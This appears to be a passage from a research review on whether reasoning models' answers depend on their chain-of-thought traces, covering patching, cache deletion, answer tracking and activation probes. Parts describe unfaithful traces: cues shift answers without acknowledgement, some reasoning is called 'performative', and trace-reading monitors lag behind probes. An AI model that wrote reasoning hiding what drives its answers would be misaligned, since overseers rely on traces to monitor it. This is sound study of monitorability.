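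Patching the number in the trace worked in the earlier layers but stopped working in later ones. Around the same layers, patching the last tokens before the answer began to work. We would expect this if the middle layers carry the number from the trace to the answer. The reasoning-focus heads are in roughly the same layers.

The task was very artificial. OpenAI's o1 wrote 200 pairs of two-choice questions, of which at most 59, 67 and 22 remained for the three models after checks on length and format. The team replaced each model's own endings with standard phrases and added padding to line up the two texts token by token. They report then dropping cases where the two logits differed by more than 5 (odds of about 150 to 1), which would remove the answers that were hardest to change.

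More importantly, the patched token states the answer. The effect was stronger when the trace and the solution both used the "boxed" command for the answer, which suggests that the model was partly copying whatever followed that command in the trace. The experiment is good evidence that a model can copy an answer from the end of a trace. It doesn't test whether the model used the working that led to the answer, and these models presumably know how many sides a pentagon has without any working.

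### Blocking access to the trace

A more direct test would mask the whole trace while the model writes the visible solution, then measure accuracy. Some of the closest evidence comes from research on saving memory by deleting parts of the KV cache, which stores the values that later tokens use to access earlier ones.

In *Dynamic Thinking-Token Selection for Efficient Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ranked the tokens of finished traces by how much attention they received from the answer. When the model was given the question and only the top 30% of trace tokens, its accuracy was nearly the same as with the full trace, and much higher than with a random 30% or the lowest-ranked tokens. This suggests that attention identifies useful tokens, although the top 30% probably includes the trace's conclusion, which the model could copy.

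Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Random Attention*, seem to find the opposite. They deleted cached tokens at random while the model was still reasoning, separately in each attention head, and always kept the question. The cache shrank to about a quarter of its normal size (a third for LiveCodeBench):

| Task | Qwen3-4B: full → reduced | Phi-4-reasoning: full → reduced | Qwen3-32B: full → reduced |
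|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 93.9% → 87.4% | 92.2% → 91.0% | 95.0% → 89.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | 56.2% → 53.0% | 70.7% → 67.8% | 70.3% → 68.3% |
| AIME 2025 and 2026 | 64.2% → 61.0% | 67.7% → 66.2% | 71.5% → 66.4% |
| HMMT | 46.2% → 43.8% | 44.4% → 43.0% | 55.9% → 50.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 80.7% → 74.4% | 69.7% → 66.7% | 88.6% → 80.6% |

Methods that chose tokens by their attention scores or similar signals did no better overall. The two studies are compatible because they removed different things. Guo and colleagues' random selection deleted words from the text, so the model had to read fragments. Wang and colleagues deleted each token from some heads but usually not all of them. If a layer has eight heads that each store their own copy of the tokens and keep a random quarter of them, about 90% of tokens survive in at least one head. The model had also already read much of the deleted text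 when it computed the surviving values. To check this, Wang and colleagues planted facts in the cache. The model almost never retrieved a fact stored in one head but almost always retrieved one stored in several.

One of their control conditions, which is closer to a true mask, kept only the question and the most recent stretch of text, which was just over 1,000 tokens for MATH-500. Qwen3-4B still scored 84.3%, about ten points below its normal accuracy. When the question could be deleted too, the score fell to 24.6%. The model can evidently do without most of an old trace once it has restated what it needs, but the question usually appears only once.

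The model may still have needed to write the older text. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) reports an example from a model that reasons in a chain of internal vectors. Corrupting every vector except the last left the answer unchanged, but the model needed the earlier vectors to produce the last one.

*CASE* (2026) instead masks the answer's attention to the instruction, so that the answer has to rely on the written steps. But the model attended to the instruction while writing those steps, so their stored values can hold more information about the instruction than their words do.

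### How the predicted answer shifts

Another approach is to track the model's predicted answer as the trace grows. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly of kinds where Sprague and colleagues had found that written steps helped little. After each step, they asked the model for an answer and recorded the probability of the option it eventually chose.

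One study compared three instruction-tuned chat models, two reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning (Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B) and three models distilled from R1. After reasoning, the chat models changed their initial answer in 25% of cases, the reasoning models in 24% and the distilled models in 65%. The distilled models often corrected a wrong first answer. The reasoning models' changes were corrections more often than the chat models' changes were.

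Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that distilled models rely heavily on their written steps. That may be right, but a model that is just bad at answering immediately would produce similar results. On a question with four options, a random first answer would differ from the final one 75% of the time, not far above the distilled models' 65%. The distilled models also started out much less certain. Their high rate of changed answers therefore shows that they need some text before they can answer well, but it is weaker evidence of how they would do after a short worked solution.

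The probability of the final answer stayed mostly flat for the chat models and Qwen3-32B, except on GPQA's graduate-level science questions. It moved more for QwQ-32B, even when the model's answer stayed the same. For the distilled models, it often jumped near the end, sometimes at the very last step. A late jump could mean that the model needed the whole chain, as Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest, or only that the last step states the answer.

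The researchers also added misleading cues, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, and examined the cases where a cue changed the answer. In distilled models, the probability of the suggested option often rose during a trace that never acknowledged using the cue, so the trace influenced the answer without being faithful. In the reasoning models, the probability was high from the start, even when the trace acknowledged the cue, so the trace had little room to influence the answer.

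### Decoding the answer before the trace states it

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations (its internal values), to predict which of four options the model would eventually choose. They compared the probe with forcing the model to answer immediately, and with a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that read the trace so far and judged whether the model had settled on an option.

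| Measure | Easy (MMLU-Redux) | Hard (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|
| R1: probe accuracy, averaged over the trace | 88.0% | 67.8% |
| R1: difference between probe and monitor in rate of improvement | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS: the same difference | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| R1: tokens saved by stopping early, with 97% of accuracy kept | 68% | 50% |

On the easy questions, the probe could usually predict R1's final answer from the start of the trace, while the monitor matched the probe's accuracy only later. On 215 of 522 questions, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout the trace. On one of these questions, about the meaning of "New World Order", R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call such text "performative". On the hard questions, the probe and the monitor improved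 together, at least for R1. This contrast fits Jia and Mu's finding that errors in written steps affect the answer more on harder tasks.

The size of the gap depends on the monitor, which was told not to answer unless the text clearly favoured one option. A monitor with looser instructions might have closed the gap sooner. The probe was also trained only on the easy questions, which could explain some of its lower accuracy on the hard ones, although forced answers showed the same pattern.

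A successful probe may also be detecting only the option the model is about to name, since the activations must contain whatever the model needs to write that name, whether or not it will be the final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested for this on puzzles with several candidate answers. At the token just before the chain of thought first named a wrong candidate, they trained one probe to predict that name and another to predict the final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1%, close to its chance level of 18.6%. A probe could predict the final answer reliably only just before the model wrote it, with accuracy rising from 18.2% sixteen tokens before to 85.7% one token before.

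This probably doesn't explain Boppana and colleagues' results on easy questions. Han and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with thinking on, and there the final answer was much easier to read than the next option to be named. A model can recall many MMLU answers but has to work out the puzzles. However, the two experiments also used different models and probes, so the cause of the reversal is unclear.

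Even when a probe can read the answer, the model may be unable to give it. In the distilled R1 models, forced answers were less accurate than the probe, and the gap grew as the trace went on. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, the accuracy of forced answers fell in the second half of the trace. The unfamiliar prompt may have disrupted these models, as Boppana and colleagues suggest for the smallest one. On easy questions, the full R1's forced answers were at least as accurate as the probe early in the trace, so the model could already use the answer at that point.

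### Text written after the answer settles

Models often keep writing long after their predicted answer has stopped changing, even on hard problems. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that 32% to 67% of reasoning tokens come after the last change of answer on GPQA Diamond, AIME 2026 and Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test across many subjects. *Concise-9B* (2026) calls these tokens "slack". Stopping where the slack begins would by definition give the same answer, but that point is known only after the trace has finished.

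An answer that looks settled partway through the reasoning may still change. *CALM* (2026) tested this with R1-Qwen-7B on OlympiadBench. Stopping as soon as two trial answers in a row agreed gave 46.0% accuracy, compared with 56.4% for the full trace.

Average accuracy over time can also make continued reasoning look useless when it isn't. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026), accuracy among unfinished traces fell after about 2,000 tokens because traces on easier problems had finished and dropped out of the average. The traces still running between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens gained 8.5 points of accuracy for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 20.0 points for one with 7 billion.

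The position of the last change is also weak evidence of whether the model needed the text before it. Suppose a model would answer correctly at once, but follows a mistaken idea for 3,000 tokens before returning to its first answer. The last change comes at token 3,000, although the model needed none of that text. In another trace with the same last change point, all 3,000 tokens might be essential steps in a calculation.
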